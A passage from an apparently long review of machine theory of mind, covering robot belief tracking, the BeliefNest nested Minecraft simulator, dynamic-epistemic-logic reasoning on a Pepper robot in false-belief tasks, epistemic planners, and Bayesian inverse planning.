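| perfect | estimated | A* | 0.359 |
| detected | perfect | A* | 0.347 |
| detected | estimated | perfect | 0.344 |
| detected | estimated | not filled in | 0.345 |
| detected | perfect | perfect | 0.378 |
| perfect | estimated | perfect | 0.376 |
| perfect | perfect | A* | 0.378 |
| perfect | perfect | not filled in | 0.378 |
| perfect | perfect | perfect | 0.360 |

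The results all lie within 3.4 centimetres of each other, and giving the robot perfect information throughout worked no better than relying on its own perception. Noisy detection, which worried Yuan and colleagues, evidently did not limit performance in these simulated rooms. Filling in the path also made no measurable difference, but a robot that trails the person rarely has a gap to fill. The method may well matter more for a robot that has its own work to do and meets the person only occasionally.

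A bigger problem is that the robot's estimates are compared with the beliefs of a simulated person who notices everything in view and updates those beliefs with the same matching procedure as the robot. The error therefore measures how closely the robot can reproduce its own procedure from someone else's viewpoint. If the procedure handles an empty shelf in a way that no human would, the simulated person does the same and the error stays low. Kolb and Feigh's cooks had already shown how far real people depart from perfect perception. Kolb and colleagues suggest replacing "seen" or "not seen" with a degree of confidence that depends on how long an object was in view and how far off to the side it was.

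Besides the initial map, which the person is assumed to share, the robot needs a notification whenever an object enters or leaves the house. Because the simulator tended to fail, scenarios were limited to about 90 seconds, too short for a person to forget much. Kolb and colleagues plot only one episode in detail, though they found similar results from other random starting points.

They then used the two records to decide what to tell the person. The robot listed the objects that the person was wrong about, according to the records, and a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, picked those that mattered for an activity such as making a sandwich or doing the laundry. When the model received one object at a time and reasoned before answering, 77% of the objects it picked were relevant (precision), but it picked only 41% of the relevant ones (recall). When it received the whole list at once, precision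 fell to 56% and recall rose to 86%. Kolb and colleagues prefer the one-at-a-time version because they expect people to mind a wrong recommendation more than a missing one. That version may be right for laundry, but it would be a poor choice for warning people about factory hazards, another application they mention.

These scores come from 207 questions about one episode. Random picks had a precision of 0.08, which suggests that fewer than twenty of the questions concerned a relevant object. The answer key is a handmade list of which object classes go with which activity, and it contains nothing about beliefs. The scores therefore show how well the language model judges relevance, and they would be the same if the person had known where half of the objects were.

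Kolb and colleagues also ran the code on a real mobile robot, a Stretch RE2. Despite substantial hardware limitations, the robot kept its own map, recognized a person and inferred a belief state for them. The researchers present this as a demonstration and give no accuracy figures. To measure accuracy, they would have to find out what the person really believed, for example by asking them to mark on a map where they think things are. According to Kolb and colleagues, nobody has yet collected such answers in a realistic home or workplace.

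## Nested simulators: BeliefNest and its false-belief tests

BeliefNest, by Sagara and colleagues, represents each belief state as a running copy of the world rather than the usual list of objects and their positions. Each copy has its own region of a Minecraft world, laid out as the believer believes it to be. If the observer thinks that Sally thinks the diamond is in the left-hand box, one region contains a left-hand box with a diamond in it and a figure of Sally that can walk over and open it. The observer predicts what Sally will do by letting this figure act.

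One region represents reality and the others represent beliefs. Each belief region contains figures of the characters, and those figures can have their own belief regions. A figure's actions in a belief region don't change anything in the reality region.

### Three layers of coloured blocks

Sagara and colleagues illustrate the nesting with two agents in a room divided by a wall. Agent 1 can see a red block and a green one, and agent 2 can see the green block and a blue one. Neither agent knows about the block the wall hides from it.

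| World | Blocks in it |
|---|---|
| Reality | red, green, blue |
| What agent 1 believes | red, green |
| What agent 1 thinks agent 2 believes | green |
| What agent 2 actually believes | green, blue |

To get the third row, the program puts a figure of agent 2 into agent 1's world and works out what it can see there. The wall hides the red block from it, and there is no blue block in that world to see, so only the green one is left. Sagara and colleagues write $s_Z$ for the state of the world at the end of a chain of agents $Z$, and $b_i^Z$ for what agent $i$ believes in that world. This belief becomes the state of the next world down:

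$$s_{Z\|i} = b_i^Z$$

The sign $\|$ adds $i$ to the end of the chain, so $s_1$ is what agent 1 believes and $s_{12}$ is what agent 1 thinks agent 2 believes.

Agent 1 is wrong about agent 2, who also sees the blue block. The error is unavoidable because, apart from what the programmer puts there at the start, an object can enter a deeper world only from the world above it. The robot's mistake about the plate in Kolb and Feigh's cooking game has the same cause. A person in agent 1's place might notice agent 2 staring at a spot behind the wall and suspect that something was there, but Minecraft has no block that represents an unidentified object.

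### How a change travels down

Every world runs the same loop, at its own pace. In plain words, it goes like this:

```
repeat:
    if this world is in control mode:
        s   <- the current state of this world
    if this world is in follow mode:
        s   <- the next belief state to arrive from the world above
        rebuild this world to match s
    for each agent i in this world:
        o_i <- what i can see in s
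        b_i <- update(b_i, o_i)
        send b_i to i's own world
```

Suppose the observer watches Anne move the diamond from the left box to the right one while Sally is behind a wall. The region representing reality is in control mode, meaning characters act in it and the game determines what happens. The program reads this region's state, which now has the diamond on the right, and then processes each character in turn. The observer can see the boxes, so the program updates the diamond's location in the observer's belief state and sends the result to the observer's world.

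That world is in follow mode. It waits for a belief state and then changes to match it, so its diamond also moves to the right-hand box. The loop then processes the figures in that world. Sally's figure is behind the wall, where the observer saw her go, and cannot see the boxes. The update therefore leaves the diamond in the left-hand box in her belief state, and the program passes that state to the innermost world, which represents what the observer thinks Sally believes.

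In the region that represents reality, the program also computes the real Sally's belief, but it never passes that belief to the observer's world. The two versions of Sally's belief agree in this example, but they can differ.

To predict what Sally will do, the programmer switches the innermost world to control mode. It stops taking updates from the world above it, and the figures in it begin to act, producing what Sagara and colleagues call a virtual timeline. The last part of the loop keeps running, so imagined events still pass down to any worlds below. If Anne's figure sees Sally's figure walk to a box, a deeper world can show what Sally would expect Anne to conclude from that.

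The programmer can undo an imagined episode only by creating a named branch of the timeline before it starts. Switching back to that branch restores the last state recorded in it. An agent could use branches to try out several plans from the same starting point and then carry out the best one. Sagara and colleagues leave this to the user, and neither of their tests compares plans. Using simulations to choose a plan is unlikely to be easy. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) deals with when an agent should consult a simulator and how it should interpret the outcome.

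### How GPT-4o acts for Sally

The figures run JavaScript programs built from ready-made actions, such as walking, breaking a block or taking something out of a chest. In the tests, GPT-4o writes these programs. BeliefNest fills in a prompt template with a description of one chosen world, which is the innermost world for Sally's next action.

The appendix contains a complete example prompt. It gives Sally's coordinates, states that she can't currently see Anne, and lists two chests that she has seen before but can't see now. The history under the heading for Sally's perspective contains one event, in which she puts a diamond into one of the chests. The task is to get a diamond from a chest. The prompt also lists one diamond in the first chest and nothing in the second.

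GPT-4o therefore only has to read a two-line inventory and write code that opens the right chest, without working out what Sally believes. A newer model would have little to improve on. Sagara and colleagues intended this. They cite evidence that language models have trouble keeping perspectives apart, so they want the simulator to separate the belief states before the model receives one. As a result, a correct prediction is evidence about the simulator but almost no evidence about the language model.

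A separate question is whether language models themselves understand others by a kind of inner simulation. Aoki and Kawahara (2025), in *Testing Simulation Theory in LLMs' Theory of Mind*, looked for signs of this in the models' internal representations. They found no positive evidence, but they also ran into limits of the standard technique, which is to intervene on those representations.

The prompt to GPT-4o also includes what Sally wants. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, distinguishes models of the physical world, which describe properties like position, size and material, from models of the mental world, which add beliefs, intentions and emotions. BeliefNest represents beliefs using only physical worlds. This works well for beliefs about where things are, but a world made of blocks can't represent a goal. The nested worlds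 would look the same if Sally had come back for her coat, so the experimenter has to state her goal in a sentence.

### Sally behind the wall, in view, and out of the observer's sight

In BeliefNest's version of the Sally-Anne test, the observer is a character in the room. Sally puts a diamond in the left box and walks off, and Anne moves it to the right box while the observer watches. Sagara and colleagues vary where Sally goes and whether the observer can see her there.

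| Where Sally goes | What she believes | What the observer thinks she believes | Predicted action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind a wall, with no view of the boxes | left | left | opens left box |
| To a spot with a view of the boxes, where the observer can see her | right | right | opens right box |
| To a spot with a view of the boxes, where the observer can't see her | right | left | opens left box |

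Together, the first two versions rule out both shortcuts described earlier, but the version in which Sally watches unseen is the most interesting. Whether she watches unseen or in plain view, Sally sees Anne move the diamond and knows that it is on the right, but the observer's knowledge differs between the two versions. A program with access to the game's data could cheat by looking up the real Sally's belief, and it would then answer "right" both times. BeliefNest gives different answers, which is good evidence that the belief it attributes to Sally depends on what the observer could see.

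The expected answer is nevertheless false, because the observer predicts that Sally will open the left-hand box and she will open the right-hand one. In the classic story, the child correctly recognizes that Sally is mistaken about the marble, whereas here Sally is right about the diamond and the observer is mistaken about her. Sagara and colleagues conclude from the three results that BeliefNest can accurately construct other agents' beliefs. That is true of the first two results. In the third, BeliefNest constructs an inaccurate belief for Sally, though it correctly represents how the room looks to an observer who has lost sight of her.

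The observer in this test would be justified in thinking that Sally may not know about the move, but not in being certain that she doesn't. It saw her go out of its own sight, but she could still have had a view of the boxes and watched the whole thing. Its evidence is weaker than if it had seen her get on a train before Anne touched the diamond. In that case, it would be reasonable to conclude that Sally missed the move, even if she was secretly following it through a camera.

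The certainty comes from assuming by default that beliefs persist. *Hybrid-Logical Reasoning in False-Belief Tasks* (2013), which formally proves the correct answer to the Sally-Anne question, relies on a "principle of inertia", under which a belief persists unless there is a belief to the contrary. This is harmless in the classic story because we know that Sally was away and can't have formed a contrary belief. BeliefNest's observer lacks the information to tell whether she has formed one, but the program still keeps the old belief, treating the lack of a record that Sally saw the move as a record that she didn't.

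A different default would have given the opposite answer. An observer that assumed Sally knew the truth unless something suggested otherwise, as we assume a stranger knows the way when we ask for directions, would have predicted the right-hand box. It would have been correct only by luck, since it would have made the same prediction if she had gone to a spot with no view.

Even BeliefNest's own rule does not always lead the observer to conclude that an unseen agent is ignorant. The update leaves anything the observer can't see unchanged. Taken literally, this includes Sally, so her figure stays where the observer last saw her, and the program computes her view from there. If the observer had last seen Sally facing the boxes, her figure would have "seen" Anne move the diamond, and the observer would have been just as certain that Sally knew about the move.

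A single running world can't represent the doubt this situation calls for, because a chest in it either contains a diamond or doesn't. A list can record doubt, as when the robot of Ferreira and colleagues changed a missing book's position to "unknown". The single world would cause the same problem one step later in the ordinary version of the test. The sample prompt lists the second chest as empty. If Sally opened the first and found nothing, the update would leave her world with two empty chests and no diamond, whereas a person would look in the other chest.

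BeliefNest can represent doubt, though this requires running more than one world. The observer could keep one branch in which Sally stands where she can see the boxes and another in which she doesn't. The branches would give different predictions about which box she will go to, so the observer would know to check where she is before relying on either. It could also assign a probability to each branch. How much the doubt matters depends on the observer's goal. A helper that wrongly thinks Sally is ignorant does little harm, but a rival that wants the diamond may take its time because it expects her to go to the wrong box, and she may get the diamond first.

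The BeliefNest tests are a demonstration, with a single reported outcome for each arrangement. Repeating them would probably change little about the beliefs, which follow from fixed rules, but GPT-4o's programs can differ between calls and may fail for reasons unrelated to belief. A success rate would therefore have been useful. Yuan and colleagues reported one for their system, which worked from video and answered 81% of 200 questions about Sally-Anne scenes correctly, compared with 39% for a baseline that picked an object with matching attributes.

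BeliefNest also doesn't interpret images. It reads the positions of blocks and players from the game and computes what each agent can see, which removes most of the errors that affect a robot with a camera. *SoMi-ToM* tested vision-language models on social interactions in Minecraft and found an average accuracy gap of 40.1% between the models and people on tests from a participant's point of view. That figure can't be carried over to BeliefNest, because the tasks are different and the paper attributes part of the gap to models losing track of which resources the players had used up. Still, it suggests that Minecraft isn't easy for a model that has to rely on what it sees.

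### The ice cream van

*Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (2018) retells a story that Perner and Wimmer (1985) made up to test reasoning about beliefs about beliefs. John and Mary see an ice cream van in the park, and the seller says he will be there until later in the afternoon. Mary goes home. The seller then changes his plans and tells John that he is going to the church. On the way he runs into Mary and tells her too. The test question is where John thinks Mary goes to get ice cream. Six- and seven-year-olds can work out that the answer is the park, since John doesn't know that the seller told Mary.

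Sagara and colleagues call the two places location A and location B, and add an observer who sees everything. The program needs three nested belief worlds, with John's inside the observer's and Mary's inside John's. GPT-4o's task in the innermost world is to get Mary's figure to the ice cream seller.

The seller is heading for location B. The observer and Mary know this, and so does John, because the seller told him. Location A appears only in John's belief about what Mary believes. A program that lost track of the nesting at any point would therefore predict that Mary goes to B.

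The answer Sagara and colleagues report is also B. They explain it by John being unaware of Mary's second meeting with the seller, and say that it agrees with the expected reasoning. But if John is unaware of that meeting, he should expect Mary to go to A. *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Moral Judgment* uses a similar story with children and likewise explains that a child can answer correctly only by taking into account that one character doesn't know what the other has learned.

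The printed B is probably a misprint. The explanation fits A instead, and working through the loop by hand also gives A, as long as Mary's figure has left the scene by the time the seller does. A real failure is still conceivable. If John last saw Mary at a point from which she could still see the van, her figure in John's world may have stayed there and watched it drive off, which is the outdated position problem again. Because such a failure would also have produced B, the printed result isn't evidence that the innermost layer works, and someone would have to rerun the code to find out.

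The story also depends on what people say to each other, but the published loop describes only what agents can see. The prompt template has a place for a chat log. For the innermost Mary, that log should include the seller's promise to stay at A and leave out what he told her on the road. Sagara and colleagues do not print the prompt for this test.

### What it costs to run a world for every mind

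Before BeliefNest, *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) proposed giving robots an internal simulator of themselves and those around them, as a computational version of the simulation theory that also inspired Leonardo. *Experiments in artificial culture* describes such a robot, which typically simulates 30 possible next actions every half second, each 10 seconds into the future. This requires simulating 300 seconds in half a second, or running at 600 times real time. Minecraft at its normal speed would need five minutes to run the same trials one after another.

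The older simulator starts from the robot's current surroundings, so every agent in it faces the actual situation. BeliefNest starts each agent's simulation from what that agent believes, because a simulation can't otherwise show someone acting on a false belief.

The number of worlds can grow very quickly. If every one of $n$ characters had a world of their own at every layer down to depth $d$, the program would have to run

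$$1 + n + n^2 + \dots + n^d$$

worlds, counting reality. The Sally-Anne test has three characters and a depth of two, which makes 13. The van story, with four characters and a depth of three, would take 85. BeliefNest avoids this by letting the user add worlds as needed, and following a single chain takes only three worlds for Sally-Anne and four for the van. Someone has to choose the chain, however. The experimenters knew in advance that they would ask what John thinks about Mary, but a robot in a busy kitchen has no such advance notice. It can't simply wait for the question either. Each world stores the current belief of every agent in it, so the program can open one more layer at any time, but below that layer it has no record of who saw what.

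Money is less of an obstacle, since Sagara and colleagues estimate in the notes to the code that one belief inference in the Sally-Anne example costs less than ten cents in OpenAI fees. They also warn that a game hosted from Minecraft's single-player mode admits only eight players, which limits the size of experiments.

In the published tests, a running simulation has no advantage over a list, since two entries for the diamond would have produced the same three predictions. A simulation should be more useful when actions have consequences that would be tedious to write out by hand. Suppose Sally doesn't know that Anne has removed a block from a bridge. The observer could run Sally's plan in the simulated world based on her beliefs to predict which way she will go, then run the same plan in its own world to predict that she will fall in.

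According to its subtitle, BeliefNest is a simulator for joint action, but in both tests one character acts while the observer watches. The same researchers have since turned to tasks that two agents carry out together. *Theory of Mind and Reflection-Based Sampling with LLMs for Decentralized Sequential Decision-Making* (Terao, Sagara and Iwahashi, 2025) presents ToM-JAC, a method in which each agent plans for itself and adapts its plan during the task. According to the abstract, the method was effective in two-agent tasks in Minecraft, though the researchers still consider planning around other people's perspectives and beliefs hard for language models.

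## Nested beliefs in logic: a robot that reasons about possible worlds

BeliefNest runs a separate world for each layer of belief. Dissing and Bolander instead gave a humanoid robot a more compact diagram from which it can read beliefs of any order. The diagram comes from dynamic epistemic logic, which describes what agents know or believe and how events change this.

### Worlds and arrows

In this logic, a *possible world* is a complete description of how things might be, such as "the cube is in box 1, and Sally and Anne see each other". A diagram contains one or more possible worlds, including the actual world, and arrows between them. An arrow for Sally from world $w$ to world $v$ means that if $w$ were the actual world, Sally would consider $v$ possible. Each agent $i$ has its own set of arrows, called its *accessibility relation* $R_i$.

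An agent believes $p$ if $p$ is true in every world the agent considers possible. Logicians write $w \models p$ for "$p$ is true in world $w$" and $B_i\,p$ for "agent $i$ believes $p$":

$$w \models B_i\,p \quad\text{if and only if}\quad v \models p \ \text{ for every } v \text{ with } (w,v)\in R_i$$

Sally is unsure where the cube is if she has one arrow to a world with the cube in box 1 and another to a world with the cube in box 2. She has a false belief if her only arrow leads to a world with the cube in box 1 and the cube is really in box 2. To find out what Anne thinks Sally believes, we follow Anne's arrow and then Sally's. EnactToM uses knowledge in its goals. Logics of knowledge also give every world an arrow back to itself, because nobody can know something false.

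The worlds also contain facts about who sees whom. "Sally sees Anne" means that Sally is watching Anne and notices everything she does. Bolander (2014), in *Seeing is Believing*, introduced these facts to fix a simpler version, in which the description of Anne's move itself specified that Sally missed it. That version gave the right answer for the usual story, but it also gave Sally a false belief when she stayed in the room and Anne moved the marble in front of her. With these facts, the same description of the move works whether or not Sally is there. For ten agents, the standard notation would need 513 alternative events to describe one such move, while Bolander's needs two.

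### Sally and Anne in five states

Dissing and Bolander build on the 2018 book chapter that grew out of this work, and simplify its method. Whenever someone acts, their program updates the diagram in four steps:

1. It makes two copies of the diagram and carries out the action in every world of the new copy. The actual world is now in the new copy.
2. For agents who saw the action, arrows that start in the new copy stay within it.
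3. For everyone else, arrows that start in the new copy lead to the old one, where nothing has happened.
4. It deletes any world that no path of arrows reaches from the actual world.

The people who see an action are the person who performs it, anyone who sees that person, and anyone whose view the action changes, such as someone leaving the room.

In the robot's version of the Sally-Anne test, the marble is a red cube and the containers are numbered boxes with lids.

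| State | What has just happened | Where the cube is | World Sally considers possible | World Anne considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | Both are in the room | in no box | the actual one | the actual one |
| $s_1$ | Sally puts the cube in box 1 | box 1 | the actual one | the actual one |
| $s_2$ | Sally leaves | box 1 | the actual one | the actual one |
| $s_3$ | Anne takes the cube out | in no box | one with the cube in box 1 | the actual one |
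| $s_4$ | Anne puts the cube in box 2 | box 2 | one with the cube in box 1 | the actual one |

Up to $s_2$, Sally and Anne both see everything, so no arrow leads to the old copy of the world and the program deletes it each time. Sally doesn't see Anne take the cube out, so Sally's arrow leads from the new actual world to the old one. The last step turns these two worlds into four, two of which are unreachable. Sally's arrow again leads to an old world with the cube in box 1. One of the unreachable worlds has the cube in both boxes because the program added box 2 to Sally's outdated world, but this is harmless because no arrow leads there.

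In $s_4$, Sally's only arrow from the actual world leads to the world where the cube is in box 1, so she falsely believes that it is there. Anne's arrow from the actual world leads back to it, and Sally's arrow leads from there to the box 1 world, so Anne correctly thinks that Sally believes the cube is in box 1. In the box 1 world, everyone's arrow leads back to that same world, so Sally thinks that Anne also believes the cube is in box 1. Beliefs of every order can be worked out by following the arrows between the two remaining worlds.

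### Pepper watches the table

The robot was a Pepper, a humanoid made by SoftBank. It watched through two depth cameras on tripods, one pointed at a table with three cubes and three boxes and the other at the people behind the table. Software recognized faces and body poses, and identified the cubes and boxes by their printed markers.

The program used simple rules, called triggers, to infer actions from movement. If someone's hand entered a small sphere around a cube, the program inferred that they had picked it up. If the cube then disappeared at the opening of a box, it inferred that they had put the cube in. The program assumed that everyone the cameras were tracking saw each other and that anyone else was out of the room.

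People could ask the robot questions aloud. To answer "Where does Sally believe the red cube is?", the program looks for a box $x$ such that $B_{Sally}\,\mathrm{In}(cube,x)$ is true in the actual world. For a question about what Anne thinks Sally believes, it puts $B_{Anne}$ in front of that formula.

Fifty people who didn't know the robot played Sally and Anne in 25 trials, and the robot identified the false belief correctly every time. In most trials, however, the robot missed at least one action, usually because the marker on a fast-moving cube blurred, and someone had to repeat it. The trials therefore show that the reasoning works when the input is correct. In an ordinary office, people wouldn't repeat their movements for the robot, and a single missed move can make its answer wrong.

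Dissing and Bolander also made up a second-order task. The cube starts in box 1 and A leaves the room. B moves the cube to box 2 and leaves, and C moves it back. A then returns, moves it to box 2 and leaves again. Both A and B now correctly believe that the cube is in box 2, so a robot that always named the cube's real location would get both first-order questions right. But A didn't see B move the cube and knows that B missed A's own move, so A thinks B believes the cube is in box 1. B makes the same mistake about A. Dissing and Bolander worked the task out on paper, then acted it out in front of the robot, which answered correctly without any new programming. As far as they knew, no robot had passed a higher-order false-belief task before.

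The robot can also volunteer information. If someone says they have come to pick up a cube, the robot checks its record of their beliefs and tells them where the cube is unless they already know. Like Leonardo, it also infers from someone reaching for a box that they want a cube they believe is inside. If the cube is elsewhere, the robot says where, though its guess about what the person wants is crude.

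### What the diagram leaves out

Dissing and Bolander argue that the robot will provably pass any false-belief task, of any order, as long as it supports the actions involved and its perception doesn't fail. BeliefNest offers no such guarantee beyond the layers someone has chosen to run. But Dissing and Bolander's proof assumes that people notice everything done by anyone they see, and never forget or infer anything. Kolb and Feigh's cooks showed that real people don't behave this way.

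The robot's diagram also never represents doubt, although the logic allows it. The diagram starts with a single world, where each person has exactly one arrow, and the copying rule never gives anyone a second arrow. Suppose a colleague comes in after Sally has shut the cube in box 1. His arrow leads to a world from before her move, so the robot concludes he is certain that the cube isn't in any box, when he more likely has no idea where it is. BeliefNest produces the same false certainty because it runs a single world.

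The diagram contains no coordinates, and the robot doesn't compute sightlines for the people it watches, so it treats someone in the cameras' view as watching Anne even if they have turned to face the wall. Even with better tracking, "Sally sees Anne" would be either true or false, so the diagram couldn't represent that Sally can see Anne's face over a partition but not her hands. BeliefNest, which computes sightlines, has a clear advantage when people share a room but have different views of it.

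Running the logic takes little computation in small scenes, and the robot updated its diagram and answered questions in real time. But each unseen action can double the number of worlds. In *DEL-based Epistemic Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Bolander, Dissing and Herrmann (2021) keep the number down by merging worlds that don't differ in any fact or in anyone's beliefs at any order. In one of their tests, two agents take turns flipping a coin, and only the one who flips sees the result. Twenty flips would produce about a million worlds without merging, but merging keeps the number at two or fewer.

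### Sally watches through a window

The robot has trouble with the variant in which Sally secretly watches through a window as Anne moves the cube. Its program assumes that everyone learns of every change in who sees whom, so it can't represent a secret observer. What it gets wrong depends on whether the cameras pick up Sally's face at the window:

| | Where Sally believes the cube is | Where Anne thinks Sally believes it is |
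|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | box 2 | box 1 |
| Robot, if the cameras detect Sally | box 2 | box 2 |
| Robot, if they don't | box 1 | box 1 |

If the cameras detect Sally, the program concludes that she and Anne see each other. If they don't, it concludes that Sally has missed the move. It is then right about what Anne believes only because Anne also wrongly thinks Sally missed it.

Bolander's original method solves this problem, though his own example uses John, Mary and a bar of chocolate. Anne doesn't notice when Sally starts watching her. The diagram then has an actual world in which Sally sees Anne and another in which she doesn't, and Anne's arrow leads to the second. When Anne moves the cube, the program checks in each world whether Sally sees the move. In the actual world Sally does, so she believes the cube is in box 2. In the world Anne considers possible, Sally doesn't, so Sally's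 arrow leads from there to an old world with the cube still in box 1. Anne therefore thinks Sally believes the cube is in box 1.

The robot would need more than better cameras to reach this answer. Dissing and Bolander's published rule checks who sees whom only in the actual world. This works as long as every change in who sees whom is public, because who sees whom is then the same in every world. But if someone told the program about Sally's secret, the rule would treat her as having seen the move in every world, including the one Anne considers possible. The robot would then wrongly answer that Anne thinks Sally believes the cube is in box 2. To fix this, the programmers would have to go back to checking each world separately.

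### When a mistaken person finds out

In the usual story, Sally eventually opens box 1 and finds it empty. The standard way to represent such a discovery is to delete the worlds that conflict with it. But the only world Sally considered possible had the cube in box 1, so she is left with none. An agent believes a statement if it is true in every world she considers possible. With no such worlds, this condition holds trivially for every statement, so Sally believes everything, including both that the cube is in box 2 and that it isn't.

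Dissing and Bolander's robot avoids this because looking into a box isn't one of the actions it recognizes, but its rule for removing objects leads to a different odd result. Suppose Sally opens box 2 instead and takes the cube out. The program removes the cube from box 2 in every world of the new copy. In the world Sally considers possible, the cube was in box 1, so it stays there. The diagram then shows Sally holding the cube while believing it is in box 1. Ferreira and colleagues' much simpler list handles such discoveries better, because it can change an object's position to "unknown".

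The usual remedy in this field is to rank worlds by plausibility. An agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds it finds most plausible, and if evidence rules those out, it falls back on the next most plausible ones. Bolander says his method would need such a ranking to handle stories with false announcements, including the one about the ice cream van.

In *Towards Epistemic-Doxastic Planning with Observation and Revision*, Engesser, Herzig and Perrotin (2024) represent beliefs more simply. For each person and each fact, they store two yes-or-no values: whether the person has a true belief about the fact, and whether they have a "mere belief" about it, which is one that doesn't rest on currently observing the fact.

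| True belief? | Mere belief? | Status | Sally and the cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | knowledge | she is watching it |
| yes | yes | lucky belief | she has left, and it hasn't moved |
| no | yes | false belief | she has left, and Anne has moved it |
| no | no | no belief | she has never seen it |

When Anne moves the cube, the program flips the first value for everyone who has a mere belief about where it is. If she puts it back, Sally's belief is again true by luck. When Sally looks, the program sets the values to "yes" and "no", and she now knows where the cube is, whatever she believed before. The method also handles scenarios with Sally at the window. In one version, she looks only after the move and has to correct her belief. In another, Anne then notices her.

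This simplicity limits what Engesser and colleagues can represent. They stop at second-order beliefs, and they can't represent Anne seeing that Sally isn't watching the cube unless Anne also knows whether Sally's belief about the cube is true, false or missing. The second limit is serious because people often notice that someone isn't looking without knowing what that person believes.

### Planning what others will believe

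In *epistemic planning*, a program doesn't only track beliefs as other people act, but also searches for actions that will lead to certain beliefs, such as a sequence after which Sally knows where the cube is but Anne doesn't know that Sally knows. This problem is undecidable for dynamic epistemic logic in general, which means that no program can determine in every case whether a plan exists. Practical planners therefore restrict what they can represent. With the restrictions of Engesser and colleagues, epistemic planning is no harder in principle than ordinary planning.

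In *Efficient Multi-agent Epistemic Planning*, Muise, Belle and colleagues (2021) limit how deeply beliefs can be nested and exclude beliefs that contain "or", such as "Sally believes the cube is in box 1 or box 2". This lets them turn every possible nested belief into a yes-or-no variable and give the problem to a standard planner. In one test, agents walk along a corridor and announce a secret, truthfully or not, to anyone within earshot. The goal specifies who should end up believing what.

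| Agents | Highest order of belief | Variables | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 54 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 1 | 62 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 3 | 558 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 3 | 2,262 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 5 | 18,702 | 59 |
| 5 | 5 | 222,262 | out of memory |

Each additional order of belief multiplies the number of variables by up to twice the number of agents, because each agent may believe a statement or merely consider it possible. All the program's plans had eight steps, so the extra computation comes from the number of possible beliefs, not the length of the plan. Muise and colleagues say that most of the interesting uses they have found need only first- or second-order beliefs. If they are right, the unlimited depth of dynamic epistemic logic is less useful in practice than its ability to represent doubt, which their planner mostly lacks. The planner in *A General Multi-agent Epistemic Planner Based on Higher-order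 Belief Change* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2018) allows beliefs with "or" and includes belief revision, but it needs more computation.

Muise and colleagues' planner also assumes that it controls every agent's actions, but a robot can't control the person it works with. Bolander and colleagues give the example of a robot helping someone look for her glasses. If its plan is simply to find them and announce where they are, and she finds them first, it may still announce, "I found your glasses! They are in your hands!" Their planner instead produces a policy, which specifies what to do in each situation that may arise, and checks it from the perspective of whoever acts next. In a test problem where a robot and a person are each looking for a cube, the robot looks into the boxes it can reach and mentions only the person's cube. However, because this planner uses a logic of knowledge, it can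 represent a person who doesn't know where her glasses are but not one who is wrong about it.

Shekhar, Favier and Alami (2024), in *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions*, consider a person who leaves for a while and wonders what the robot is doing. The person and the robot have to put cubes from different tables into different boxes, and there are two boxes. While the person fetches a white cube from the other table, the robot puts a red one in box 1. The person can imagine four possibilities, with the red cube still on the table, in the robot's hand, in box 1 or in box 2. When they return, they see that the cube is neither on the table nor in the robot's hand. If the boxes are transparent, they also see which one it is in, and the robot doesn't need to say anything. If the boxes are opaque, two possibilities remain, and the person can't safely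 put the white cube in either box. The robot then waits for a question or tells them that box 2 is empty.

With a third cube, the robot has another option. It can hold a yellow cube from its own table until the person returns, then put it in box 1 while they watch. Since cubes from the same table belong together, the person can work out where the red one is without being told. The robot times its action according to what its partner will learn from seeing it, which none of the belief trackers described so far can do.

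Working this out in advance takes a long time. Shekhar and colleagues' planner needed 14 seconds for two cubes and opaque boxes. For three cubes, it needed 16 minutes if the robot could take up to two actions while the person was away, and about three and a half hours if it could take up to four. They recommend the method for short face-to-face tasks. They report planning times and example plans, but no trials with people.

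## Predicting actions from beliefs and beliefs from actions

To predict what Sally will do, an observer has to consider her goal as well as her belief, and assume that she is roughly rational. This means that she usually picks actions that would serve her goal if her beliefs were true.

The standard formula puts these together. Let $u_g(a,s)$ be the value of action $a$ to someone with goal $g$ if the world is in state $s$, after subtracting the effort. Sally doesn't know the state for certain, so the expected value $Q$ is an average over all the states she considers possible, weighted by the probability $b(s)$ that she gives each one. The higher an action's expected value, the more likely she is to choose it:

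$$Q_g(a,b)=\sum_s b(s)\,u_g(a,s),\qquad P(a\mid b,g)=\frac{e^{\beta Q_g(a,b)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q_g(a',b)}}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how reliably she takes the best option. At zero she acts at random, and at high values she almost never makes a poor choice.

Suppose that finding the diamond is worth 1, opening an empty box is worth 0, and $\beta$ is 2.2. If Sally is sure that the diamond is on the left, she opens the left-hand box with probability 0.9. The diamond's actual position doesn't affect this probability. An observer that made the egocentric error of using its own belief that the diamond is on the right, instead of Sally's belief, would give the right-hand box a probability of 0.9.

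Effort can also affect which box Sally tries first. Suppose she thinks the diamond is on the left with probability 0.6, but the extra effort of walking to the left-hand box lowers its value to her by 0.3. The left-hand box is then worth 0.3 to her and the right-hand box 0.4, so she will try the right-hand box first about 55% of the time, even though she thinks the diamond is more likely to be on the left.

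### From action back to belief

An observer can also run the formula backwards. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a belief and a goal once the observer has seen what Sally does:

$$P(b,g\mid a)\ \propto\ P(a\mid b,g)\,P(b,g)$$

The last factor is the prior, the probability the observer gave that combination beforehand. The sign $\propto$ means the products must still be divided by their total so that they add up to 1. *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2009) proposed this as an account of how people understand actions, and *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) applied it to beliefs and desires jointly.

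It offers a way to avoid the mistake BeliefNest's observer made when it lost sight of Sally and was certain that she hadn't seen Anne move the diamond to the right-hand box. Suppose a more careful observer gives a probability of 0.3 that Sally saw the move, perhaps because about a third of the places where she could be standing have a view of the boxes. It also assumes that she wants the diamond and will walk to the right with probability 0.9 if she saw the move and 0.1 if she didn't. Sally then walks to the right.

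| Did Sally see the move? | Prior | Chance that she walks right | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| No | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

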